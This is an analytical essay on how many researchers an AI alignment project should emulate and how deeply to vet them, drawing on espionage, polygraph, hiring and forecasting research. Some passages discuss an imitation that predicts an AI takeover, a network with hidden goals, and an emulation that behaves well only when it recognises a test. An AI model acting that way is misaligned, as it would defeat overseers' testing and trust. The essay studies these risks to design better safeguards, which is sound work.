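# Choosing which researchers to emulate: careful vetting of a few against a wider range of views

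## Emulated researchers and why somebody must choose them

An emulated researcher is a computer system meant to think and judge as a particular researcher would. The idea comes mostly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people want. Alignment researchers are few and work at human speed, while the systems they worry about improve quickly, so some people have proposed copying the researchers. Some writers have imagined thousands of copies of the most productive research groups, running orders of magnitude faster than the originals and finishing the work within years or even months.

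Under any such plan, somebody has to decide whose thinking the computer will copy, and whether to copy two people or fifty. Choosing two leaves time to examine each very closely, while choosing fifty brings in many more ways of seeing the problem, but also some people whom nobody has examined carefully. Hardly anyone has written about this exact choice, so most of the useful evidence comes from the theory of committees, forecasting, research on hiring, and recent experiments with AI imitations of people.

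### Three ways to copy a researcher

The most literal way to emulate a researcher is a brain upload, also known as whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps. Scientists record activity in a living brain to learn how its neurons behave. After death, they preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each section finely enough to show individual synapses, the junctions between neurons. Software traces the wiring through the images, and people correct its mistakes. Modellers then build a network of simulated neurons with that wiring, adjust it until it reproduces the recorded activity, and connect it to a real or virtual body. Fewer people will volunteer because the scan destroys the brain.

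To make a machine-learned imitation of a person, developers record what the person does in many circumstances and train a neural network to predict the person's actions from the circumstances. This method doesn't model the brain's wiring. If the predictions are good enough, the network can act in the person's place, but the training doesn't require it to reach its answers the way the person does.

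The cheapest way to emulate a researcher is to build the imitation on a base model, which is a general language model. Developers gather everything the researcher has written, from papers to social media posts, and either train the base model further on it or put it into the model's instructions. They repeat this when a better base model comes out. The researcher can answer the same questions as the imitation and grade how good a substitute it is.

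Zanichelli and colleagues would call only the upload an emulation. They define a simulation as something that matches a system's outputs, and an emulation as something that matches them by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can copy the diarist's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make one up. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

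The looser usage, which counts any system built to stand in for a particular researcher as an emulated researcher, suits the question of whom to copy because that question comes up whatever the method. The strict distinction between emulating a researcher and copying their outputs still matters a good deal, because research consists largely of situations the researcher has not written about yet, where a copy of their outputs is most likely to behave differently from the person.

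### What exists in 2026

None of the three forms of emulated researcher exists at the needed fidelity. Uploads are much further off than language-model imitations of particular people, which already exist, and experimenters have begun to measure how closely these match the people they imitate.

The gap is clearest in the raw data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90% of the individual neurons in any animal. The closest attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The largest piece of human tissue mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, roughly a millionth of the brain. People had fully checked 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells.

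*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, adds that no complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain exists yet, and that the most advanced simulation of a whole organism is still one of *C. elegans*. That simulation reproduces some basic movements but cannot learn, because its synapses are frozen. The memo treats learning as the hardest part. A frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, which is too short for research. If the modellers got the rules of learning slightly wrong, the copy would probably stay coherent but drift from the original in temperament and habits of learning, much as a person changes under long-term medication. This should worry anyone choosing whom to copy, because all the evidence about a candidate's character comes from before the scan.

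A well-publicised claim in March 2026 made the field look more advanced than it is. The San Francisco startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and posted a video of a virtual fly walking and grooming beside a flickering brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system worked. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activated sensory neurons in an existing, simplified model of the fly's roughly 140,000 brain neurons. The model ran for 15 milliseconds, then software read a small, hand-picked set of output neurons and turned their activity into commands like "walk forward". A separate model of the body, with its own controllers for walking and grooming, carried out the commands. Replacing the brain model with a few if-then rules would have produced much the same video.

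The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington wired a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the hybrid to walk. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, told the magazine that the company's fly was not a full copy. This bears fairly directly on emulated researchers. A system can produce the right behaviour with the wrong brain, so sounding like the original doesn't show that an imitation reasons like it.

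The newest large project is a "digital twin" of the human brain, which Stanford University announced on 2 November 2026. Its team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The project does not aim to model individual neurons, and much of its data will come from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and cannot resolve them. Even complete success would produce a good predictor of brain activity rather than an upload in the strict sense. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects human-level AI to arrive first, and estimates that even superintelligent AI would then need about a year to produce an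 upload, because slicing and imaging a brain is slow physical work. Alignment research that has to happen before then can use only the machine-learned forms of emulation.

### The case for copying researchers, and its limit

The usual argument for the plan comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who posts on the Alignment Forum as johnswentworth. He makes it with some reluctance, ranking the idea as the best of the dumb ones. Imitations of the researchers, he reasons, will do no worse than the researchers would have done, and since a computer can run them faster than real time they may do better. Imitation also gives developers a simple thing to train for. A network that succeeds at it is about as well-intentioned as the person it copies, which may fall short of perfect but is what alignment research had to rely on anyway. (He sets aside the separate danger that training produces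 a network with hidden goals of its own.)

Wentworth objects that imitation can improve humanity's chances only by a limited amount. He measures the improvement in bits, where each bit doubles the chance of survival. If humanity has a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI, it needs five bits. At one in a million, it needs about twenty. He thinks imitation can safely provide only a few bits, so it would mainly help a civilisation that was already close to solving the problem.

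Suppose someone asks a language model, which is trained to predict text, for a post that he will write in 2050. The post is useful only if it goes well beyond everything he has written so far. But a model that extrapolates too well may predict that AI will have taken over by 2050. The most accurate prediction of the post is then whatever that AI would publish under his name, presumably to help its takeover. Nobody knows how much room there is between extrapolating too little and extrapolating too much.

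Changing the model's internals so that it assumes a world without a takeover has limited benefit. If only one in a million worlds avoids a takeover, most of those probably do so because of an unlikely event such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, and few of them contain researchers still working normally. An upload avoids this problem because it can work in a stable simulated environment where no takeover is coming.

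Commenters on the post proposed fixes. In one, the imitated researcher repeatedly wakes up on the same day with a written record of all the earlier work. The system then never has to predict the distant future, and it can occasionally check its predictions against the living person. Another commenter pointed out that an unlikely world can still consist of ordinary events. For example, a particular run of plausible weather on election days might put cautious politicians into office. A model could simulate that world without much difficulty, although it might also assign a higher probability to a powerful AI having arranged the weather.

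The repeated day looks like the better fix, since it removes most of the danger from future AI, but it does not overcome the limits of the researcher who repeats it. An idea that this researcher would never take seriously, on any of a thousand repeated days, will not appear in the record. The original argument has the same weakness. Even if imitations do no worse than the researchers would have done, the value of their work depends on how good those researchers are. Wentworth comes close to this point when he allows that he might spend the coming decades repeating old ideas, and suggests asking the model for a colleague's posts in that case.

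An older scheme, called HCH, relies entirely on one person. The name stands for "humans consulting HCH", and the definition is deliberately circular. In the scheme, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine. He can split a hard question into parts and give them to the machine, which is equivalent to giving them to other Hughs, who can split them again. The hope is that this endless tree of consultations defines what Hugh would conclude with unlimited time to think. But every Hugh in the tree would also share his blind spots and any dishonesty.

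### Wyeth's proposal

Cole Wyeth takes the idea further in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) by making emulation the main route to aligned AI. He starts by arguing that emulation proves alignment is possible, because scanning a person's brain and running the copy faster would produce a more capable mind that still largely wants what the original wants. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. He also finds it plausible, though he calls it a very strong claim, that any perfectly aligned successor to a person must be an emulation of that person.

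Since nobody can scan a brain well enough, Wyeth would train a neural network to imitate the person. He takes seriously a standard objection that predicting someone is harder than being them. A predictor has to give sensible odds to everything the person might have done, not just act as they would, so a network that does this well may have to be cleverer than its subject. Wyeth would make the prediction easy at first by feeding the network live data from the person's brain and body. Developers would then supply older and older data, so that the network gradually has to do the thinking itself. He insists on starting with an untrained network because, if something went wrong, a large base model might already be smarter than the person. That rules out the cheap version built on a language model, which he doubts would carry over properly to new situations.

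He admits that the method would probably yield less capability than ordinary AI training for the same computing power. It would also need a very carefully controlled environment, so that the network has to predict only the person, not the world around them. He is unsure how hard that would be to arrange.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* agrees that a true emulation would be a mostly aligned mind, but identifies another weakness in such plans. If a project lacks data about the brain and fills the gaps with machine learning, the result will include mechanisms the person never had. It might match the original for thirty seconds, then slowly diverge as it learns in an inhuman way. The essay makes this argument about brain uploads, but it applies at least as strongly to an imitation that consists of machine learning from the start. Choosing the person carefully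 guarantees less when more of the system comes from elsewhere.

A commenter objected that some people would be terrifying as superhuman minds. Wyeth replied that he had in mind a fairly large number of people, so that the decent ones could restrain the rest. He meant more than ten once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. He also said that the first few batches should be carefully selected, for philosophical competence among other things. He does not say how to trade off careful selection against numbers, and ten seems to be a round number rather than a calculated one.

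### What each further member adds

A panel is the set of different people whom a project emulates, so many copies of one person count as a single member. A thousand copies of one mathematician can divide up a proof and catch each other's mistakes. They may diverge somewhat as their experiences differ, but they all begin with the same training and hunches. If the original thinks a line of research is hopeless, the copies will all leave it alone, so a project that wants a new view has to emulate a different person.

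Uploads would need so much computing power that someone would routinely have to choose which ones to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one upload running at normal human speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips. At the middle figure of 20,000, one per cent of the world's AI computing power would support about 20 uploads in 2026 and 50 in 2027. The 20 uploads could be twenty different people or twenty copies of one person. Each new person would also need a scan. Completing one in a year would take around 16,000 microscopes, with parts costing one to two billion dollars, and more than a thousand laboratory staff. Later scans could reuse the microscopes, and the rules by which neurons learn probably differ little between people, so the first person would cost far more to emulate than the second.

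Once a developer has a base model, adding another researcher to a panel of language-model imitations takes little more than that researcher's collected writings. Most of the work of assembling a larger panel is then finding out which researchers to trust.

Vetting means gathering evidence on whether a candidate can be trusted with the role. Vetting depth is the effort put into each candidate. If the project has a fixed total effort and spreads it evenly, doubling the number of candidates halves the depth for each.

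Vetting is meant to prevent a bad pick, a panel member who would knowingly mislead the project or misuse the role. Someone who is sincerely wrong is not a bad pick, however serious the error. Adding people with different assumptions may well help correct honest mistakes, but each addition also raises the chance of admitting someone who lies. The stakes are higher than in ordinary hiring because an emulated liar could run at many times human speed and in as many copies as the project makes.

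Viewpoint diversity has to justify this risk. It means difference in assumptions, methods and judgments about the research problem, which is separate from demographic variety. Two researchers from different continents add little to each other if they share a theory of how AI systems go wrong, while two people of the same age from the same town might add a lot if one expects current training methods to keep working as systems grow more capable and the other expects them to fail.

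The combining rule, which turns the members' answers into one result, determines how much harm a bad pick can do and how much a fresh view can help. Under majority voting, a single liar among nine members can change the result only when the vote is close. If decisions must be unanimous, the liar can block any proposal but can't pass one alone. If the project averages numerical estimates, one member's extreme answer always moves the result a little. If each member may act alone, any of them can pursue a new idea or betray the project without the others' agreement.

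## What vetting can establish about one person

Vetting can lower the chance that a bad pick joins the panel, but can't eliminate that chance. Passing a check lowers a candidate's risk by an amount that depends on how often the check catches bad candidates and how often it turns away good ones. The remaining risk also depends on how common bad candidates were before vetting.

### One candidate, four rounds

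Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the candidates would be bad picks. Each round of vetting, such as a long interview or a search through the person's past, eliminates half of the remaining bad candidates and 10% of the remaining good ones.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are bad, and each round of vetting passes 50% of bad candidates and 90% of good ones. One round leaves 25 bad candidates and 855 good ones, so someone who has passed it has a 2.8% chance (25 in 880) of being bad. This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Further rounds are easier to follow in odds. The odds that a candidate is bad start at 1 to 19, and each pass multiplies them by 5/9, the ratio of the two pass rates.

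| Rounds passed | Chance that the candidate is bad | Good candidates still standing | Good candidates lost in this round per bad one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% | – |
| 1 | 2.8% | 90% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 81% | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 73% | 12.3 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 66% | 22.2 |

Four rounds of vetting cut the risk to a tenth of its original level but also reject a third of the good candidates. The later rounds do little good because few bad candidates are left to find, while every round still turns away a tenth of the remaining good ones. In a field as small as alignment research, this can be a serious loss, because the rejected person may be the only candidate who sees the problem a certain way. A project with several seats to fill faces this loss for each one.

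A more lenient procedure would give the second round only to people who failed the first, and reject only those who failed both. It would keep 99% of the good candidates instead of 81%, but someone who passed would have a 3.8% chance of being bad, compared with 1.6% under the stricter rule.

The assumed 5% share of bad candidates matters at least as much as the procedure. Four strict rounds would leave a risk of 2.3% if 20% of the candidates were bad, and about 0.1% if 1% were. Nobody knows the real share among alignment researchers, and it would probably rise once people understood what the role offered, since that would attract anyone who wanted to abuse it.

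### Rounds that share a weakness

The table assumes that the rounds are independent, so a bad candidate who passed the first has the same 50% chance of passing the next. Error rates then multiply, as an appendix to the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains using medical testing as an example. The Council adds that any dependence between tests reduces the gain.

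It can do worse than shrink it. Suppose that half of the bad candidates lie so well that no interviewer ever catches them, while the other half always give themselves away. The first interview looks just as good as before, since it removes half of the bad candidates and leaves a risk of 2.8%. The next three interviews remove none. If they go on turning away a tenth of the good candidates each time, the bad ones make up a growing share of the survivors, and the risk climbs to 3.9% by the fourth round. The project would have done better to stop after one. (If the same good candidates stumble every time, for the same reason, the later interviews simply change nothing.)

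Real vetting presumably falls somewhere between full independence and this. A new round therefore helps most when it could catch problems the earlier rounds would have missed. For example, a good liar may charm five interviewers but has much less control over what collaborators from the past twenty years remember.

### Ten spies among ten thousand

Security agencies have long searched for a rare kind of bad employee, and one of their instruments is the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council worked out what would happen if 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, took a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. (The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is a coin toss.)

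If the examiners set the test strictly, eight of the ten spies fail, but so do 1,598 loyal employees, so somebody who fails is still about 99.5% likely to be loyal. If they set it leniently, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the spies pass. Both results assume an accuracy index of 0.90, which the Council thought real screening was very unlikely to reach.

The test flags many innocent people for each spy it catches, mainly because spies are rare. An appendix to the National Academies report gives the ratio for a test that has an index of 0.80 and catches half of the deceivers. It flags 232 innocent people for each deceiver caught when one person in a thousand is deceptive, 23 when it is one in a hundred, and about 2 when it is one in ten. With an index of 0.90, the test still flags 70 innocent people for each deceiver caught when one person in a thousand is deceptive.

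The invented vetting round would have an index of about 0.82 on the Council's statistical model, so its accuracy would not be extraordinary. It looks tolerable mainly because 5% is a high base rate. If only one candidate in a thousand were bad, the same round would reject 200 good candidates for every bad one, and the case for very deep vetting would depend entirely on how much harm that one person could do.

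The evidence behind the polygraph figures applies poorly to choosing a panel. All 57 studies that the Council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where an examiner can ask about a particular act, such as taking a file. Screening has to rely on vaguer questions, and screening job applicants also requires inferring future conduct from past conduct that may be quite different, such as drug use. Panel selection is an extreme case of this, because candidates have never run as a thousand copies and so have no past conduct in that situation to ask about.

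A determined candidate can also prepare for vetting. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Cuban intelligence trained two American recruits, Marta Velazquez and Ana Montes, in 1985, in a course that included practice polygraphs. Montes later became the top official on Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and passed information to the Cubans for 17 years.

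Doctors sometimes screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but generally when a more accurate follow-up test exists. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, and advised agencies to treat a failed test, at most, as a reason to investigate. It also worried that people who trust a weak test relax their other precautions. A panel project could easily make this mistake by trusting its vetting so much that it lets every member act alone. Congress told the Energy Department to revamp its polygraph programme in light of the Council's report, but the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the screening to abolishing it.

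### When the intention to betray arises

Better screening of applicants would still have missed most known spies, because they had not yet decided to spy. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, assembled public information on 150 Americans who spied or tried to. They concluded that very few people apply for a security clearance intending to commit espionage, and that most spies decide later, through some mixture of opportunity, need and events in their lives.

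Thomas Cavanagh was an engineer at Northrop with access to secret documents on stealth aircraft. In 1984 his marriage failed and his debts mounted. His five-yearly reinvestigation was approaching, and he feared that the investigators would discover the debts and take away his clearance, and with it his job. Partly because he feared this vetting, he tried to sell documents to the Soviets, and the FBI caught him.

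Warning signs are common among spies but aren't enough to identify one. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of spies had at least one problem that the clearance rules treat as a concern, such as debt, drug use or divided allegiance. Their data could not show how many loyal employees also have such a problem. If 40% did, having one would only double the odds that an employee was a spy, for example from one in a thousand to roughly one in five hundred. Similarly, 27% of the spies had recently been through something like a divorce, a death or a new love affair, but so have many people who never spied.

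Repeating the checks caught fewer spies than one might expect. At least six people obtained or kept their clearances while they were spying. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents, despite a lavish lifestyle and conflicting stories about how he paid for it. Herbig and Wiskoff still want agencies to move resources from initial vetting to continuing checks, because the people who did the most damage had usually held trusted positions for years.

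Some spies did plan ahead. According to Herbig, the Cubans recruited Velazquez while she was a graduate student, before she had access to secrets. They told another recruit, Walter Kendall Myers, to look for a job that would give him access, and he spied for them for about three decades with his wife's help. Such cases might be more common among candidates for emulation, since a government would gain far more from placing its own person on the panel than from one ordinary spy.

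The records also include only spies who were identified and publicised. Someone who intended betrayal from the beginning and hid it well is especially likely to be missing, so the finding that few spies began with that intention is weaker than it looks. Looking for a foreign handler would not help much with the others. Richards Heuer, a researcher at the Defense Security Service, counted about three-quarters of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage over twenty years as volunteers, or as recruits of a close friend who had volunteered.

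A CIA article traces espionage to a vulnerable personality, a life crisis and an opportunity. Someone vetting a researcher can look for the vulnerable personality, but the crisis may not have happened yet, and the project would provide the opportunity.

### What hiring methods predict

Hiring is much easier to study, because every employee performs well or badly at something. Psychologists measure a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The usual figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter until 2022, when Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that the true values were considerably lower.

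The disagreement is over a statistical correction. When an employer hires only people with high scores, its employees' scores differ little, which weakens the correlation between scores and job performance. Analysts therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. They based the size of the adjustment on studies that tested applicants and followed them into the job. But about 80% of the studies they adjusted had tested existing employees, whom employers had mostly chosen by other means. Those employees' scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores would, so the large adjustment inflated the result.

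Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare the old and new estimates in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Structured interviews, which use the same planned questions for everyone, fell from 0.51 to 0.42 and are now the best single method. Unstructured interviews fell from 0.38 to 0.19. Integrity tests, the closest method on the list to vetting, fell from 0.41 to 0.31, and their value varies so much between workplaces that it would be below 0.05 in about one in ten.

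Critics reply that the new figures mostly amount to leaving the correction out, and that the revision depends on too many subjective decisions. This dispute hardly matters for choosing a panel, because even at the old value of 0.51, a structured interview would account for only about a quarter of the variation in performance. Combining methods helps. Sackett and colleagues put the average validity across combinations of up to five methods at 0.47, close to the 0.51 implied by the old figures.

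These numbers are for predicting job performance, and vetting probably predicts trustworthiness less well. Suppose, generously, that a structured interview predicted both equally well, and that trustworthiness followed a bell curve, with the worst 5% of candidates as the bad picks. To reject half of the bad picks, interviewers would also have to reject about 18% of the good candidates. With an integrity test, the figure would be about 25%. The 10% in the invented example therefore looks optimistic for any single method. At 18%, four independent rounds would reject more than half of the good candidates.

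### Testing the emulation as well as the person

Sackett and colleagues found in their review that methods resembling the job itself, such as tests of job knowledge, generally predict job performance better than measures of broad traits. A project that emulates a researcher can go further than any employer, because it can watch the emulation do the work before relying on it.

The project could save the emulation's state, put the emulation in a situation, then restore the saved state and run the situation again with one detail changed. For example, it could give the emulation a chance to falsify a safety result when nobody appears to be watching. The restored emulation would not remember earlier trials, whereas a living candidate would remember the first trap and look out for the second. If the emulation went through 300 varied trials without betraying the project, that would show, with 95%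 confidence, that it betrays the project in fewer than 1% of situations like those in the trials.

The situation that matters most may differ from the ones in the trials. An emulation that can tell a test from a real opportunity will behave perfectly in every test, so all three hundred trials would share one weakness, as the four interviews do. Alignment researchers would be unusually good at spotting such tests, since some of them design similar ones for AI systems. The project can make the trials more realistic, but it can't give an untested emulation real power to see how it behaves.

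The person's own history is therefore still useful evidence. It covers decades of behaviour with real consequences, much of it from before anybody had heard of the role. Testing the emulation would reveal faults introduced by copying, which no examination of the original person could find. The two kinds of evidence go wrong for different reasons, so using both is more informative than gathering more of either one.

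How much the person's history matters depends on how the project makes the copy. An upload would presumably inherit a researcher's secret grudge, but a language model trained on the researcher's papers might not, because the grudge isn't in the papers. For this second kind of emulation, interviews with former colleagues may reveal little about the system, and the project should probably put most of its effort into testing the system itself.

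One assessment also covers every copy. A government has to vet each of its employees, but a project that runs a thousand copies of one mathematician needs to vet only that mathematician, and could spend years doing it. However, any mistake in the assessment would apply to every copy. If a thousand different employees each have a 0.5% chance of being bad, about five of them will be, and the others may notice. If the mathematician has the same 0.5% chance, there is a 99.5% chance that all the copies are fine and a 0.5% chance that they are all bad, with no honest colleagues to notice.

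### Change after the vetting

Vetting describes a person at the time of the vetting, and the espionage cases suggest that a change in circumstances can change what people are willing to do. The change would be extreme for an upload, which would wake up cut off from its family, with a new home, a strange employer, and more influence over the future than any scientist has had. Herbig lists separation, relocation and conflict at work among the crises and triggers that preceded espionage. Most people live through such things without betraying anybody, so they don't imply that an upload would. But nobody has ever held this role, so no record of ordinary life can show how a person would behave in it.

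A project could guard against this with the repeated-day scheme that commenters suggested for imitations of Wentworth, restarting the emulation each morning from the state in which it passed vetting. The vetting results would stay current, but the emulation would learn only what fits in its written record. If the project lets the emulation learn normally, it needs to keep testing it, for the same reason that Herbig and Wiskoff favour continuing checks on employees. They cite research suggesting that random checks work better than predictable ones, which seems at least as likely to hold for an emulation that reasons about when the next test will come.

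### The ethics of testing an emulated mind

If the emulation can suffer, much of this testing is hard to defend. The project would deceive it hundreds of times, perhaps by staging disasters, and erase its memory of each trial or delete the copy that went through it. An ethics board would not approve doing this to a human volunteer. The objection is strongest for an upload, which would have the most in common with a human mind. It is harder to assess for a language-model imitation, because nobody knows whether such systems feel anything.

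Consent answers part of the objection. The researcher can agree to the tests before being copied, and the emulation will remember having agreed. But people who take part in experiments can normally change their minds, and a project that controls the emulation's memory can restore it to the moment before it refused to go on. For consent to mean anything, the project would need a rule that a refusal stands even after a reset.

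However, everybody else has an interest in not giving great influence to an untested mind, and the emulation would probably agree if it is as decent as the project hopes. That seems enough to justify some deceptive testing, but it does not justify cruelty, which could also backfire. Herbig and Wiskoff found that, among the spies who volunteered and gave a single motive, nearly a fifth cited disgruntlement with their workplace. An emulation that worked out how the project had treated its earlier copies would have better grounds for a grievance than most of those spies.

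The project should therefore use the mildest trial that would reveal the fault, and tell the emulation beforehand that some of its situations will be staged. It should also skip any trial that could only reveal faults the earlier ones would have caught. The fiftieth version of the same trap may distress the emulation as much as the first, but it provides almost no new evidence.

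## How much each further person reduces the panel's error

Each extra panel member takes effort to vet, and the easiest benefit to calculate is accuracy. Suppose the members all answer the same question with a number, such as the probability that a safety method will still work on next year's AI systems, and the project averages their answers. The average is usually closer to the truth than a typical member's answer because some people guess too high and others too low. Jack Soll, a professor at Duke University, asks his students how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre bottle. According to the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, a random student's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two students' guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. The gains shrink quickly, at a rate that depends mostly on whether people make the same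 mistakes.

### Error correlation and the effective number

The error correlation between two people, written ρ, measures how much they tend to err in the same direction on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together.

Take n members whose errors average out to zero over many questions. Each member's errors have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors contains σ² once for each member and ρσ² once for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

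σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

A larger panel shrinks the part that is divided by n and leaves the rest alone. If the members were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. Comparing the two expressions gives the panel's effective number, which is the number of fully independent people who would be equally accurate:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This number stays below 1/ρ however large the panel grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

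| Error correlation ρ | 3 people | 6 people | 12 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the panel from six people to twelve reduces its typical error by only about 7% and doubles the number of people to vet. Finding six people with a correlation of 0.1 instead would reduce the error by 23%. Those six would be more accurate than any number of equally skilled people with a correlation of 0.3.

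Nobody seems to have measured ρ for alignment researchers. It is probably well above zero, since they read the same papers and often trained in the same few places. *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) lists other fields where experts' errors correlate positively, including sports predictions, sales forecasts and doctors' estimates of whether intensive-care patients will survive.

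### Mistakes that everybody shares

The formula assumes that the members' errors average out to zero. If every member overestimates by the same amount b, the panel's average squared error is b² plus the variance above. Adding members doesn't reduce b², because it doesn't depend on n. Twelve researchers who all trust the same flawed experiment will repeat its mistake, and their agreement will make the mistake look better supported. Biases in opposite directions cancel, which is one reason to want members who learned the subject in different ways.

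*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that real data rarely support the assumption, often made in popular accounts of the "wisdom of crowds", that individual guesses are unbiased. It analyzes 15,455 forecasting contests among professional economists. Averaging their forecasts reduced the error only slightly, from about 22% for a randomly chosen economist to about 20%.

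### When a weaker person is the better choice

Suppose a project has one strong researcher and can add another. Call the strong researcher's typical error (the standard deviation) 1 and the newcomer's s. If the project gives them equal weight, the variance of their average is (1 + s² + 2ρs)/4. The pair beats the strong researcher working alone when this is less than 1, which means

s < √(3 + ρ²) − ρ

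If the errors of a strong researcher and a second researcher have a correlation of 0.2, the second researcher's error can be up to 54% larger than the strong researcher's before the pair does worse than the strong researcher alone. At a correlation of 0.8, the limit falls to 11%.

In practice, the project would choose between candidates. Adding an equally strong colleague who thinks much like the first researcher, with a correlation of 0.8, would reduce the variance only from 1 to 0.9. A candidate with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it more, even with 40% more error.

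The same thing happens in a larger panel. If six equally good members have errors that correlate at 0.3, the error variance of their average is 0.417 times that of one member. Adding a seventh like them reduces it to 0.400. Someone whose errors correlated at only 0.1 with each of the six could have a 63% higher standard deviation of error and reduce the variance just as much.

Adding someone whose errors differ from the others' doesn't always help. Someone who answers at random makes errors uncorrelated with everyone else's, but they are so large that they would usually make the average worse. If a project knew each member's error, it could give weaker members less weight and so benefit from much weaker people. At a correlation of 0.2, even a newcomer with four times the strong researcher's error would help slightly. But choosing the weights requires a long record of scored answers, and guessing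 them may work worse than weighting everyone equally.

In *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues derive a more general condition that allows for bias, unequal skill and any set of weights. They find that a group gains most over its members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, so the best person to add is the one who differs most from the rest. Twelve people can't all disagree strongly with each other, though, because the average correlation among twelve equally accurate people can't fall below −1/11. They also find that a weighted average almost always beats trying to pick the best member, unless the project can identify that member with certainty.

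Their definition of a wise crowd is fairly undemanding, though, because the crowd only has to beat a member drawn at random. When they reanalysed a sports betting experiment in which the information given to participants had made their predictions more biased, the crowd passed this test without being particularly accurate. A panel could likewise beat its average member and still be too unreliable to trust with a decision about advanced AI.

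### Majority votes

Many of a panel's decisions would be yes or no, such as whether a safety argument holds. The best-known result about such votes is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that members err independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises with every two members added, and approaches certainty. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves both parts. If each member is right 80% of the time, a three-member panel's majority is wrong 10.4% of the time and a nine-member panel's 2.0%. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

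When panel members' errors are correlated, adding more people can't reduce the majority's error to zero. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each voter as having a hidden score that is partly shared with the other voters. If each member is right with probability p, a majority vote of infinitely many members is wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, which isn't quite the same as the correlation between the final right and wrong answers. If members are right 80% of the time, the majority's error is 6% at a correlation of 0.3 and 14% at 0.6.

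Li and Hai measured a correlation of about 0.6 between AI models from different families. Between repeated runs of the same model, the correlation was close to 1, and taking the majority of three runs made almost no difference. This is why a thousand copies of one mathematician should count as a single panel member.

People can have correlated errors without talking to each other, because some questions mislead almost everybody. Suppose that 70% of a panel's questions are straightforward, with each member having an 80% chance of being right, and 30% are misleading, with each having only a 40% chance. A single member is right 68% of the time. The majority vote of a nine-member panel is right 77% of the time, the best result for any panel size. As the panel grows beyond nine, it gains little on the straightforward questions, gets more of the misleading ones wrong, and slowly falls back towards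 70%. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute modelled votes on mixtures of easy and hard questions and also found that groups of moderate size often do best.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises. They defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. In the example, that claim fails beyond nine members because so many of the questions are misleading. I suspect this is a real danger in alignment, where the most important questions concern systems unlike any people have experience with. But there is no good way to count the misleading questions in advance.

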